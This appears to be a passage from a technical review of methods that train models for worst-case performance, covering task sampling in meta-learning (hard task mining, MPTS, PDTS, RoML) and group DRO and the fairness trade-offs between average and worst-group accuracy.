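In a last experiment, Lv and colleagues applied the selection to CLIP, a pretrained image model, using MaPLe, which adapts CLIP to new tasks through a small set of learned prompts. Selecting the worst half of each batch raised both average and tail accuracy on 150 unseen 5-way 1-shot tasks, and the smoother threshold raised both a little further. The method can therefore work with a pretrained network much larger than those in the earlier tests, though CLIP dates from 2021.

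The experiment also made the extra computation more visible. To base each update on the same number of tasks as before, a program has to adapt to and score 1/(1 − α) times as many tasks, or twice as many at α = 0.5. Lv and colleagues report that this increases memory use and training time, and they name the extra computation as the main limitation. TR-MAML avoids it by keeping a running weight for each kind of task, but it needs a list of those kinds in advance. Predicting which tasks will be hard before adapting to them can also reduce the computation.

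## Does choosing hard tasks beat sampling tasks at random?

Most meta-learning programs draw their training tasks at random, which takes less work than choosing hard ones. In two broad comparisons, a simple method that keeps returning to the hardest tasks seen so far usually lowered average accuracy. Newer methods predict which tasks will be hard and also try tasks whose difficulty is uncertain. They have beaten random sampling by one or two percentage points in image classification and by more in some simulated robot tasks, but almost all of that evidence comes from one research group.

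### Hard task mining with six meta-learners

*The Effect of Diversity in Meta-Learning* (Kumar, Deleu and Bengio, 2022) adapted online hard example mining from object detection to few-shot tasks. The sampler draws tasks at random until it has stored about 50. After that, it fills half of each training batch with the hardest stored tasks and the other half with random tasks, so that new ones keep coming in.

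They tested this sampler, random sampling and six other samplers with six meta-learners. MAML and its simpler relative Reptile learn starting weights. Prototypical networks and matching networks compare each query image with the support images. MetaOptNet refits only the final classifier, and CNAPs uses the support set to compute some of the network's parameters directly. They evaluated every model on the same 1,024 randomly drawn test tasks.

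Hard task mining lowered average accuracy by 0.3 to 7.9 points in all 18 comparisons on 5-way 1-shot tasks from Omniglot, mini-ImageNet and tiered-ImageNet (a larger set of photographs). Seventeen of these losses were statistically significant, but the significance test appears to cover variation between test tasks and not between training runs, so the losses of under a point could still be due to chance. On 20-way Omniglot tasks, mining raised the accuracy of one learner, MetaOptNet, from 90.20% to 91.56%.

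The results were more mixed on Meta-Dataset, which combines ten image collections. The table compares mining with random sampling, and its last column gives the average change in accuracy over the ten collections.

| Meta-learner | mini-ImageNet, random | mini-ImageNet, mining | Meta-Dataset collections improved | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 48.86% | 48.30% | 10 of 10 | +0.8 |
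| Reptile | 41.42% | 40.44% | 2 of 10 | −1.8 |
| Prototypical networks | 48.56% | 47.45% | 5 of 10 | +0.1 |
| Matching networks | 43.84% | 43.05% | 5 of 10 | −0.5 |
| MetaOptNet | 55.02% | 47.11% | 7 of 10 | −0.1 |
| CNAPs | 64.48% | 59.62% | 1 of 10 | −3.6 |

Mining therefore helped in half of the 60 comparisons on Meta-Dataset. MAML gained on every collection, but it had hardly learned these tasks, since its accuracy with random sampling ranged from 22% to 35% and guessing gives 20%. CNAPs, the most accurate learner on seven of the ten collections, lost the most.

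Two of the collections, traffic signs and the everyday photographs of MSCOCO, were not used in training, so they measure performance on new domains. On traffic signs, MetaOptNet improved from 39.23% to 41.56%, while CNAPs fell from 52.75% to 47.09%. On MSCOCO, five of the six learners improved, by 0.2 to 1.6 points.

In regression, mining hard tasks mostly made results worse. When fitting sine curves from five points, it raised MAML's mean squared error from 0.94 to 1.17 and Reptile's from 0.37 to 0.84.

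Another of their experiments suggests why the choice of tasks mattered so little. MAML was trained on a single batch of 32 sets of classes, with new images of the same classes each time. It reached 48.78% accuracy on mini-ImageNet, practically the same as with random sampling. If 32 sets of classes are enough, choosing harder sets is unlikely to help much.

Kumar and colleagues report only average accuracy, so their results show how mining affects the average but not whether it improves accuracy on the worst tasks, which is its purpose.

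### A sampler that weighs three properties of a task

Wang, Qiang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Task Sampler Learning for Meta-Learning*, ran a similar comparison with twelve samplers and eleven meta-learners on four image data sets. Hard task mining lowered average accuracy in 39 of 42 comparisons. The largest loss was 15 points, for prototypical networks on tiered-ImageNet, where Kumar and colleagues had measured a loss of only 4. The paper's results for prototypical networks on mini-ImageNet are inconsistent, with mining raising accuracy by 0.6 points in the first table of results and lowering it by 2.1 in the main one.

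Two earlier samplers adjust to the model during training. One picks pairs of classes that the model confuses, and the other schedules tasks according to the training loss. Both often beat random sampling on ordinary image tasks but did worse than random sampling when the tasks came from several different collections.

The paper's own method, the Adaptive Sampler, draws tasks at random and then weights them. A small neural network computes each weight from three properties of the task:

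- **Diversity** measures how much the image features differ from one another. Two feature vectors of length one span an area of 1 if they are at right angles, but only 0.5 if the angle is 30 degrees. The measure extends this idea to many vectors.
- **Entropy** measures how widely the features are spread within each class. It is low when images of the same class have similar features.
- **Difficulty** is the squared difference between the loss gradients on the support images and those on the query images. It is high when the two sets would pull the model in different directions.

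After each update, the program uses the meta-learner's performance to adjust the small network, which then weights the next batch. According to the theory behind the method, a good task has high diversity, low entropy and low difficulty. This is almost the opposite of hard task mining, because a support set that misrepresents the query images counts against a task.

The Adaptive Sampler beat random sampling in all 42 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. On mini-ImageNet, MAML's accuracy rose from 48.51% to 51.91%, but prototypical networks' accuracy barely changed, from 49.29% to 49.37%. These are again average accuracies, so they don't show whether accuracy on the worst tasks improved.

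### Predicting the loss instead of measuring it

DR-MAML and similar methods measure the loss on many tasks that they then discard, nine out of ten at level 0.9. Model Predictive Task Sampling (MPTS), which *Nature Communications* has accepted, replaces these measurements with predictions. Wang and colleagues, whose lead author also led the work on DR-MAML, describe a cycle of four steps:

1. Draw a pool of candidate tasks at random, for example twice as many as the batch needs.
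2. Give a description of each candidate to a small prediction model. Repeat the prediction with random variation inside the model to get a mean predicted loss m and a standard deviation σ.
3. Score each candidate and train the main model on those with the highest scores.
4. Record the actual losses on these tasks and use them to update the prediction model.

The score is

$$\gamma_0\,m+\gamma_1\,\sigma$$

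where the two constants γ₀ and γ₁ set the balance between high predicted loss and uncertainty. Suppose both are 1. A task with a predicted loss of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 2.1. A task with a predicted loss of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8 scores 2.3, so the sampler prefers it. The uncertainty term makes the sampler try tasks it knows little about, which hard task mining does only through the random half of its batches.

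Each task needs a description in numbers. A sine curve's amplitude and phase are enough, and a robot's description might be its mass and target speed. For images, CLIP's text encoder can produce the description.

The predictions only have to rank the tasks roughly. On sine curves, the correlation between predicted and actual loss stayed between 0.4 and 0.8 and fell during training. Giving uncertainty more weight in the score lowered the average error, and leaving out the predicted loss made the results worse.

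### Results on images

Wang and colleagues used MaPLe to train prompts for CLIP on 5-way 1-shot tasks from six data sets related to ImageNet. The table shows CVaR at 0.9 followed by average accuracy, both in percent and averaged over ten runs. "Measured selection" computes the losses on twice as many tasks as it needs and trains on the half with the higher losses. The last two rows give computation relative to random sampling.

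| Data set | Random | Measured selection | Hard task mining | MPTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-CG | 76.9 / 89.2 | 77.5 / 89.5 | 76.5 / 88.6 | 78.2 / 89.9 |
| ImageNet-CI | 80.4 / 91.2 | 80.5 / 91.4 | 77.1 / 88.8 | 80.9 / 91.6 |
| ImageNet-CS | 76.2 / 89.3 | 77.8 / 89.8 | 77.8 / 89.9 | 78.5 / 90.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 76.7 / 89.4 | 77.4 / 90.3 | 76.8 / 90.7 | 78.0 / 91.1 |
| ImageNet-S | 82.6 / 93.5 | 83.9 / 94.3 | 82.2 / 94.2 | 84.9 / 94.8 |
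| ImageNet-R | 88.3 / 96.0 | 88.9 / 96.4 | 88.7 / 95.3 | 89.8 / 96.9 |
| Running time | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.09 | 1.01 |
| Memory | 1.00 | 1.61 | 2.54 | 1.01 |

MPTS did best on every data set. Its gains over random sampling ranged from 0.36 points, for average accuracy on ImageNet-CI, to 2.32 points, for the worst 10% of tasks on ImageNet-CS. Averaged over the six data sets, it raised tail accuracy by 1.5 points and average accuracy by 1.0. Measured selection gained about half as much and took a third more time. The gains are small, but most are several times the standard error of about 0.2 points.

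The table also reports tail accuracy for hard task mining, which Kumar and colleagues did not. Over the six data sets, mining was 0.3 points below random sampling in tail accuracy and 0.2 points below it in average accuracy. On ImageNet-CI, it was 3.3 points below in the tail and 2.4 points below in average accuracy. Mining therefore did not trade average accuracy for better tail accuracy in these tests.

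Wang and colleagues also tested the method outside few-shot learning. They tuned CLIP's prompts on ImageNet, treating each labelled image as a task, and evaluated the result on four collections of images from new domains, such as sketches and artistic renderings. Compared with random sampling, the method raised accuracy on the worst 10% by 1.3 to 3.0 points and average accuracy by 0.5 to 1.2 points. The worst 10% must refer to groups of images, probably classes, because the worst 10% of single images would all be misclassified.

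The largest gain in the tail was on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong. MPTS raised accuracy on the worst 10% from 15.35% to 18.38%. Measured selection barely changed accuracy on the worst 10% and reduced average accuracy from 49.88% to 48.42%. Even with MPTS, accuracy in the tail was below 30% on all four collections.

### Hard tasks in reinforcement learning

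Discarding tasks is more wasteful in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, by trial and error, using rewards. The program has to attempt a task several times to measure how hard it is. In meta-reinforcement learning, the policy also has to adapt to a new version of the problem after a few attempts.

Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023), in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, studied how to maximize the average reward on the worst fraction of tasks. Policy-gradient methods make actions more likely when the reward R is above a baseline b, often estimated by a second network called a critic. A good baseline makes the gradient much less noisy.

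In ordinary reinforcement learning, CVaR covers the worst attempts at a single task. Changing the policy changes how often such attempts occur, and the gradient is only correct if the baseline equals the threshold of the tail. A critic's estimate can make it point in the wrong direction. In meta-reinforcement learning, the tail consists of tasks, and the policy has no influence on how often each task appears. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the gradient is then

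$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}=\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\ \big|\ \text{task in the tail}\big]$$

for any baseline that does not depend on the policy's parameters θ. Here log π is the sum of the log-probabilities of the actions taken. The formula is the ordinary policy gradient restricted to the hard tasks, so existing methods with critics still work.

Measured selection has a correct gradient, but at level 0.95 it learns from only one task in twenty. It failed to learn at all in simulations of robot movement. RoML addresses this by learning which tasks give low rewards and drawing them more often, using the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a sampling distribution to the worst tasks found so far. The policy can then learn from every task it tries, which makes training up to 20 times as data-efficient at level 0.95.

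RoML improved rewards on the hardest tasks in both navigation and robot movement, using the same settings as the original algorithms. It also raised the average reward in some experiments. RoML requires control over the choice of training tasks, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible with real users.

### Measured selection fails on Lunar-Lander

In Lunar-Lander, a policy controls the engines of a simulated spacecraft. The main engine's strength varies from task to task, and the policy gets no practice attempts before it is scored, so the problem is zero-shot rather than few-shot.

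*Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (Wen, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up accepted at NeurIPS 2026, gives the clearest figures. On the worst 10% of tasks, random sampling had an average reward of 185.5, compared with 96.8 for measured selection and 93.7 for Group DRO. Both of these methods are designed to improve results on the worst tasks, but their reward there was about half that of random sampling.

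Wang and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their experiments. They explain that always picking or upweighting the worst cases does harm when many of those cases are unsolvable. They say MPTS avoids this because its uncertainty term keeps it from training too much on a limited set of difficult tasks.

Most of the hardest Lunar-Lander tasks are probably solvable, since MPTS averaged 251.8 on its own worst 10%. A more likely explanation is that a partly trained policy cannot yet land with a weak engine, and has few successes to learn from if it practises on little else. Hard task mining, which keeps half of each batch random, also beat random sampling, reaching 215.7. Wang and colleagues do not offer this explanation for mining's failure on ImageNet-CI or test whether it applies there.

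They also tested the policies on engine strengths outside the training range of 4 to 20, using values from 1 to 4 and from 20 to 23. All the methods struggled with the weakest engines, though MPTS did best on the difficult cases. Measured selection gave erratic results even with the strong engines, which make landing easier.

### Why a larger pool can make things worse

With MPTS, ranking too large a pool of candidate tasks makes results worse, even though the predictions take so little compute that a program could rank thousands of candidates before each update. On sine curves, a pool eight times the batch size gave worse results than a smaller one. *Fast and Robust* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance collapsed at the same pool size when a simulated two-legged robot had to walk at different speeds.

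As the pool of candidate tasks grows, the selected tasks become too similar. Suppose engine strengths are spread evenly from 4 to 20 and weaker engines are always harder. With a pool twice the size of the batch, the hardest tasks range from 4 to about 12. With a pool eight times the size, they range from 4 to about 6, and with 64 times, from 4 to 4.25. Qu and colleagues prove that, when difficulty has a single peak, the chance that all selected tasks lie close to that peak approaches 100% as the pool grows. In its meta-reinforcement learning experiments, MPTS had to mix in randomly drawn tasks to avoid this problem.

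Posterior and Diversity Synergized Task Sampling (PDTS) scores whole batches instead of single tasks. A batch's score is the sum of its tasks' predicted losses plus a bonus that grows with the distances between the tasks' descriptions. Finding the exact best batch is intractable, but a simple approximation works. PDTS also draws one random prediction of each task's loss instead of using a mean and standard deviation. A task with an uncertain loss will sometimes get a high prediction by chance, so the sampler still explores.

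With a pool 64 times the batch size, PDTS beat random sampling by more than 8% on the worst 10% of tasks in three robotics simulations, and by 73% on Lunar-Lander. In one of the robotics simulations, it reached random sampling's best average reward 2.4 times as fast. When Lunar-Lander's engine strength was outside the training range, PDTS's performance dropped less than that of the other methods.

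Qu and colleagues also compared PDTS with RoML, using a meta-learner called PEARL and a simulated running robot. The table gives the average reward on the worst 5% of tasks, with standard errors over seven runs.

| Task sampling | Robots with different bodies | Robots with different masses |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 847 ± 42 | 1118 ± 51 |
| RoML | 855 ± 35 | 1197 ± 59 |
| MPTS | 945 ± 26 | 1209 ± 45 |
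| PDTS | 993 ± 26 | 1296 ± 41 |

RoML's lead over random sampling is within the margin of error for the first set of robots and not much larger than the margin for the second. PDTS has a clear lead over both methods. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that PDTS works only if a numerical description of each task is available and tasks with similar descriptions are similarly difficult.

### Predictions that are one update behind

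Wen and colleagues found another weakness in MPTS. The prediction model is trained on losses measured before the main model's latest update, but the sampler uses its predictions to pick tasks for the updated model. Suppose task A has a loss of 1.00 and task B has a loss of 0.95. Training the main model on A lowers A's loss to 0.85 and leaves B's unchanged. A sampler that relies on the old losses would pick A again, although B is now harder.

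They prove that the average prediction error is at most

$$\text{fitting error}+L\,\eta\,G$$

where L limits how fast losses can change with the parameters, η is the learning rate and G is the largest possible gradient. The fitting error shrinks with more data. The other term does not, because it comes from the update itself.

The remedy is to train the prediction model to use the tasks and losses from one batch to predict the losses measured in the next. When it is time to choose tasks, the model uses the latest batch to predict losses after the coming update. If the model captures how the losses are drifting, the lag term in the error becomes proportional to η² instead of η, so halving the learning rate cuts it to a quarter instead of a half. Each batch contains few tasks, so the model trains on the three most recent pairs of batches, with less weight on older pairs. None of this requires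 additional attempts at any task.

The table shows the average reward on the worst 10% of tasks in five robotics simulations, so higher is better. The policy adapts to each task in the first three simulations but not in the last two.

| Task sampling | Half-Cheetah | Walker | Reacher | Lunar-Lander | Ergo-Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −209.9 | −34.2 | −31.1 | 185.5 | 70.1 |
| Measured selection | −195.5 | −26.0 | −26.5 | 96.8 | 72.9 |
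| Hard task mining | −194.8 | −40.8 | −28.9 | 215.7 | 72.6 |
| MPTS | −184.0 | −27.9 | −33.2 | 251.8 | 75.7 |
| Look-ahead version | −180.2 | −1.5 | −27.8 | 265.8 | 78.3 |

The look-ahead version, MPTS, did best on four of the five environments. On Reacher, measured selection did best and MPTS fell below random sampling, but the differences there are about as large as the standard errors. Measured selection beat random sampling on every environment except Lunar-Lander, so its failure there is not typical. On Walker, measured selection took 34% more time than random sampling, while MPTS took 8% more.

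Further tests on Lunar-Lander suggest that looking ahead accounts for most of the improvement. When Wen and colleagues let MPTS reuse old batches in the same way, it still did worse than the look-ahead version. The look-ahead version also beat MPTS with a simpler network in place of its Transformer.

The look-ahead model was also used to choose training problems for Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model with four billion parameters. The problems came from Countdown, a game in which the model has to combine given numbers into a target using arithmetic. Accuracy on the harder version was 51.1% after training on random problems and 55.7% with the look-ahead sampler. On the easier version, it was 73.8% with random problems and 75.1% with the look-ahead sampler. The look-ahead sampler averaged 65.4% across the two versions, compared with 63.8% for the best earlier selection method.

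The sampler preferred problems that the model was predicted to solve about half the time, so this result does not test training on the hardest cases. Wen and colleagues report only average accuracy for Countdown, without margins of error, and the result covers one model and one kind of puzzle.

### Evidence from one research group

Qi Wang and Yun Qu co-wrote all three papers on predicting task difficulty: the original MPTS paper, PDTS and the look-ahead follow-up. Wang also led the work on DR-MAML, a baseline in these comparisons. The comparison in which PDTS beats RoML comes from the same group. Kumar and colleagues, Greenberg and colleagues and the developers of the Adaptive Sampler worked independently of this group, but none of them tested MPTS or its successors.

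Results vary even within the group. The MPTS paper reports that, on the worst 10% of tasks, MPTS beat random sampling by more than 20% in every meta-reinforcement learning test. In the follow-up, which uses the same protocol, MPTS was 12% better than random sampling on Half-Cheetah, 18% better on Walker and 7% worse on Reacher. Standard errors reach 20 points on Walker, so differences of this kind can arise by chance, but they still make it uncertain whether another user would get the gains first reported.

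Hard task mining on sine curves also gave opposite results in two studies. In the MPTS paper, it has some of the lowest errors, both on average and in the tail, while Kumar and colleagues found that it raised the average error. Both used MAML and the same family of curves, so the result must depend on details of the sampler or training. The MPTS code is public, so others can test this independently.

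## When must average accuracy fall for the tail to improve?

If ERM has found the model in its class with the lowest average loss on some distribution of tasks, a model in that class with a better tail can at best match its average loss on that distribution. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives this as the reason group DRO generally has lower average accuracy than ERM.

The argument also gives a lower bound on how much the loss on the other tasks must rise. If the tail contains a share *s* of the tasks, the average loss is *s* times the tail loss plus (1 − *s*) times the loss on the other tasks. Since the average loss cannot fall, lowering the tail loss by *d* must raise the loss on the other tasks by at least *sd*/(1 − *s*), or about 0.43*d* when the tail is the worst 30% of tasks.

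### Two models on ten tasks

The table shows the losses of two models on ten equally common tasks.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Seven easiest tasks | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.9 each |
| Three hardest tasks | 1.0, 2.0, 4.0 | 1.2, 1.6, 2.2 |
| Average of the seven easiest | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Average of the three hardest | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| Average of all ten | 1.00 | 1.13 |

B is worse than A on eight of the ten tasks and much better on the two hardest. If A has the lowest possible average, improving the worst three tasks by an average of 0.67 must worsen the other seven by an average of at least 0.29. B worsens them by 0.47, so there may be a compromise that worsens them less.

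Which model is better depends on how often the hard tasks come up. If they make up a share *s* of use, the average loss is 0.43 + 1.90*s* for A and 0.90 + 0.77*s* for B. The two are equal when *s* is about 41%. Above that share, B also has the lower average loss.

### How both can improve

In practice, ERM may not reach the lowest average. Training may stop at a poor solution, in which case a better task sampler could improve both the average and the tail. A model can also overfit, so the model with the lowest average loss on the training tasks may not have the lowest on new ones. And the model with the lowest average loss may not make the fewest errors, as Fan and colleagues showed with linear classifiers.

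The test may also weight groups in different proportions from the training data. TR-MAML, for example, raised the equally weighted average accuracy over Omniglot's alphabets but lowered the average weighted by frequency. In Konti and colleagues' census experiment, the new method had the highest average and worst-group accuracy, but ERM does not optimize the equally weighted average they used.

### The first gains are the cheapest

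Suppose a model must predict the same number θ for every case. The right answer is 0 in 90% of cases and 1 in the other 10%, and the loss is the squared error. The average loss is then 0.09 + (θ − 0.1)².

| θ | Average loss | Loss on the rare cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ERM) | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 (lowest worst-group loss) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Moving from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the loss on the rare cases by 17 times as much as it raises the average loss, but moving from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers it by only twice as much. The same happens whenever the losses change smoothly with the parameters, because the average loss is flat at its minimum. A small step away from that minimum barely raises the average, while the loss on the rare cases is still falling.

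*Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (Seo and Han, 2024) reports both accuracies on four data sets. FMoW contains satellite images, and its test images come from different years than the training images. The figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Data set | ERM, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
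| CelebA | 95.5 | 93.2 | 34.5 | 88.4 |
| Waterbirds | 97.2 | 95.8 | 76.3 | 88.0 |
| CivilComments | 92.3 | 90.0 | 54.5 | 67.7 |
| FMoW | 52.6 | 52.0 | 34.5 | 33.7 |

The drop in average accuracy looks small on CelebA partly because the worst group, blond men, makes up only about 0.9% of the training images. If the test images have similar proportions, a gain of 54 points for blond men adds only half a point to the average. The average still fell by 2.3 points, so accuracy on everyone else fell by about 2.8 points. On FMoW, group DRO gave no measurable gain, and the differences in both average and worst-group accuracy are within the variation between runs.

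### Models that no other model beats

One model dominates another if it is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. Choosing a dominated model therefore leaves some group worse off than necessary without helping any other. The undominated models form the Pareto front, and moving along it always makes some group worse off. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) proposes choosing the undominated model with the lowest loss on its worst group.

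They prove that, if the losses and the class of models are convex, every undominated model minimizes some weighted sum of the group losses. Their algorithm therefore searches over the weights, repeatedly training a model and then shifting weight towards the groups whose losses are at least as high as the lowest worst-group loss found so far.

With unlimited data and a model that can take any form, the best prediction for an input x has a simple formula:

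$$h(x)=\frac{\sum_a \mu_a\,p(x\mid a)\,p(y\mid x,a)}{\sum_a \mu_a\,p(x\mid a)}$$

Here μₐ is the weight of group *a*, p(x | a) is how common the input is in that group, and p(y | x, a) gives the true label probabilities. Suppose an input is equally common in two groups, and the label is positive 90% of the time in the first and 20% in the second. Equal weights give a prediction of 55%. Tripling the second group's weight lowers it to 37.5%, which helps the second group and hurts the first.

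One model is best for every group, whatever the weights, if the label probabilities are the same in every group or the input reveals which group it comes from. In Waterbirds, for example, the picture shows both the bird and the background, so the groups do not conflict in principle. The trade-off there must come from limited data and imperfect training.

Predicting deaths in intensive care is different because some patients die while others with similar clinical notes survive. Martinez and colleagues used notes from the MIMIC-III hospital database and defined eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died. Predicting more deaths raises accuracy for the groups who died and lowers it for those who survived. The table gives accuracy in percent.

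| Training | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.5 | 19.0 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 79.4 | 66.8 |
| Minimax Pareto | 76.2 | 72.6 |
| Minimax Pareto, then adjusted towards equal accuracy | 72.4 | 72.0 |

Equal sampling raised the worst group's accuracy by 4.7 points for every point of average accuracy lost. Moving from equal sampling to the minimax model raised it by only 1.8 points for each further point lost. On census records, where the groups were defined by gender and ethnicity alone, switching linear models from ordinary to minimax training left the worst group's accuracy at 80.6% and lowered the average only slightly, from 84.7% to 84.5%.

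### The levelling-down objection

The last row of the MIMIC-III table shows what philosophers call levelling down. Moving the groups closer to equal accuracy lowered average accuracy by 3.8 points and did not improve the worst group.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, describe an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients. Its developers can first reclassify some uncertain Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms. If a gap remains, they can close it by reclassifying some white patients as low risk, which misses more cancers and helps nobody. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, both reduced the gap between groups partly by lowering the better-off group's results.

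In image classification, average accuracy can fall without the tail improving. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) tested a range of fairness methods on 13 CelebA labels, with men and women as the groups. All the existing methods lowered accuracy for both groups, including the worse-off one. As with group DRO, these methods have little to correct when the network already fits the training images almost perfectly. Anything that damages the network can still narrow the gap on test images, since a classifier that guesses at random is equally inaccurate for both groups.

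This evidence concerns methods that reward equality between groups. Worst-group training instead minimizes the error of the worst group, and Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging models by their worst group. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) proves that no group does worse under the minimax model, which has the lowest possible worst-group error, than under a model with equal error in every group. If the equal-error model has error *e* in every group, its worst-group error is also *e*, so the minimax model's error is at most *e* in every group.

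A minimax model can have much lower group errors than an equal-error model. On the training data of COMPAS, the reoffending data set, the minimax model's group errors ranged from about 29.5% to 32.5%, while the equal-error model's ranged from 38% to 39%.

The proof compares the minimax model with equal-error models, not with ERM. The minimax criterion treats group errors of 20%, 10% and 5% as equal to errors of 20%, 19% and 18%, because the highest error is the same. Requiring the model to be undominated rules out the second set. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) minimizes the second-highest group error once the highest is as low as possible, then the third-highest, and so on.

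In practice, worst-case training can also fail to improve the worst case. In robot navigation, it reduced the reward on the worst goal as well as the average reward. Levelling down is therefore a practical risk of worst-group training, even though the objective does not favour it. Comparing every group's accuracy with its accuracy under ERM can detect it.

*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) also argues that Mittelstadt and colleagues do not explain why a rule that favours the worst-off should apply to groups. A group's average can rise while its worst-off members lose.

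### Hospital patients

The largest test on medical records found little benefit from training for worst-case performance. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models for five prediction tasks. For three tasks, the models used the records of 212,140 patients admitted to Stanford's hospitals to predict death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, and readmission within 30 days. For the other two, they predicted deaths in intensive care from databases with 21,139 and 30,680 patients.

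They defined groups by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity, one attribute at a time. They compared a baseline, ERM on all the patients, with a separate model for each group, equal sampling, choosing settings by the worst group's results, and five versions of group DRO. They tested every model on a quarter of the patients.

For deaths at Stanford, the baseline had an AUC of 0.827, which is the probability that it gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to one who survived. The AUC ranged from 0.73 for the youngest and oldest patients to 0.89 for those aged 30 to 44, so there was room to improve the worst groups. DRO's only improvement was slightly more accurate risk levels for patients aged 75 and over. When the groups were defined by age, it made predictions worse, particularly for younger patients. In the intensive-care databases, the baseline did best overall and in every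 group, including the worst.

One possible reason, based on the formula of Martinez and colleagues, is that the Stanford models received age, sex and race as inputs, so a flexible model with enough data could fit each group without fitting another less well.

Differences in death rates may also have misdirected DRO towards groups with high unavoidable losses. About 4.1% of the oldest patients died, compared with 0.7% of the youngest. A model that predicted the group's death rate for every patient would have a cross-entropy loss of 0.17 for the oldest group and 0.04 for the youngest. The version of DRO that subtracts this difference did the least harm across age groups.

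Small gains could have gone undetected. About 170 of the 24,638 patients under 30 died, only about 42 of those deaths would be in the test set, and the 95% interval for this group's AUC runs from 0.64 to 0.80. Pfohl and colleagues also note that, because they used large data sets and flexible models, they may have missed benefits that appear with less data or more extreme imbalance.

They recommend collecting data from more patients in the groups with low accuracy, or taking more informative measurements. Zietlow and colleagues give similar advice and tested generating synthetic training images as a substitute. With 10,000 real images and two groups, men and women, this raised average accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6% and worst-group accuracy from 85.7% to 85.9%. When they also split the groups by label, used 160,000 images and generated more for the worst group, worst-group accuracy rose from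 61.7% to 68.1%, but average accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

More data can thus move the whole front, but developers must still choose whose data to collect. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) shows that a limited sample affects groups unequally and derives the best way to divide the sample between them.

### Choosing a compromise

Diana and colleagues minimize the average error while keeping every group's error below a cap γ, the highest error considered acceptable. In each round, a group above the cap gains weight and a group below it loses any extra weight it had. On COMPAS, they applied the cap to the rate of false positives (people wrongly predicted to reoffend). The model with the lowest overall error had a false-positive rate of about 37% in its worst group. A cap of 5% gave an overall error of 39%, and a cap of zero gave 44%.

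*OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit, applies the same idea to missed diagnoses. In one example with images of skin conditions, it maximizes accuracy while requiring the classifier to find at least 70% of the positive cases in every group. Harming better-off groups does not help the classifier meet this minimum. Meeting it can still produce more false alarms, however, and *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) warns that unnecessary medical tests can be dangerous.

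A developer can instead tune the strength of the reweighting, for example by changing the CVaR level or a limit on how unequal the group weights can become. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) describes the highest group loss on validation data as a typical criterion for choosing such a limit. This criterion doesn't measure average performance, so it helps to record that too at every setting.

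Too much correction can lower worst-group accuracy as well as average accuracy. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) adapts CLIP with a setting τ that requires a larger margin for minority groups. As τ rose from 0 to 2 on three image data sets, average accuracy fell steadily, while worst-group accuracy generally peaked near 1 and was lower at settings well above the peak.

*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports the usual trade-off in one test on CivilComments with fixed text features. Its new method had 82.9% average and 48.5% worst-group accuracy, compared with 85.6% and 42.5% for group DRO. With a fine-tuned language model, Seo and Han's group DRO reached 90.0% and 67.7%, so a better network can matter far more than how a method trades average accuracy for worst-group accuracy.

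Some compromises don't require retraining the network. Seo and Han multiply each class's score by a factor chosen on validation data with group labels. If a network gives "blond" a score of 0.3 and "not blond" 0.7, a factor of 3 for "blond" raises its score to 0.9 and changes the answer to "blond". Scaling alone raised ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 34.5% to 82.8%. With 1% of the validation data, worst-group accuracy reached 79.2%, but the standard deviation between runs rose from 3 to 10 points.

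They traced the whole curve for each method by trying many scaling factors, then measured the area under it. The area was 83.0 for ERM, 77.3 for Just Train Twice and 87.3 for group DRO. Before scaling, Just Train Twice's worst-group accuracy of 75.1% was much higher than ERM's, but that gain came from its position on the curve. Its curve was worse overall than ERM's, while group DRO's was better.

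Retraining only the last layer is another option that lowers average accuracy only a little. Hill and colleagues found that it generally kept average accuracy close to ERM's on four data sets. The group-balanced version that Kirichenko and colleagues tested lowered average accuracy by between 0.7 and 4.9 points.

It is also possible to average the weights of two networks. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) does this with a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version:

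$$\theta=(1-a)\,\theta_{\text{pretrained}}+a\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

Trying another value of *a* requires no training. On ImageNet and five shifted versions of it, the best value was at most 0.4 points better on average than 0.5. The results are less reliable for worst-group accuracy. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) found a better trade-off on CelebA and one other data set, but not on all the data sets tested.

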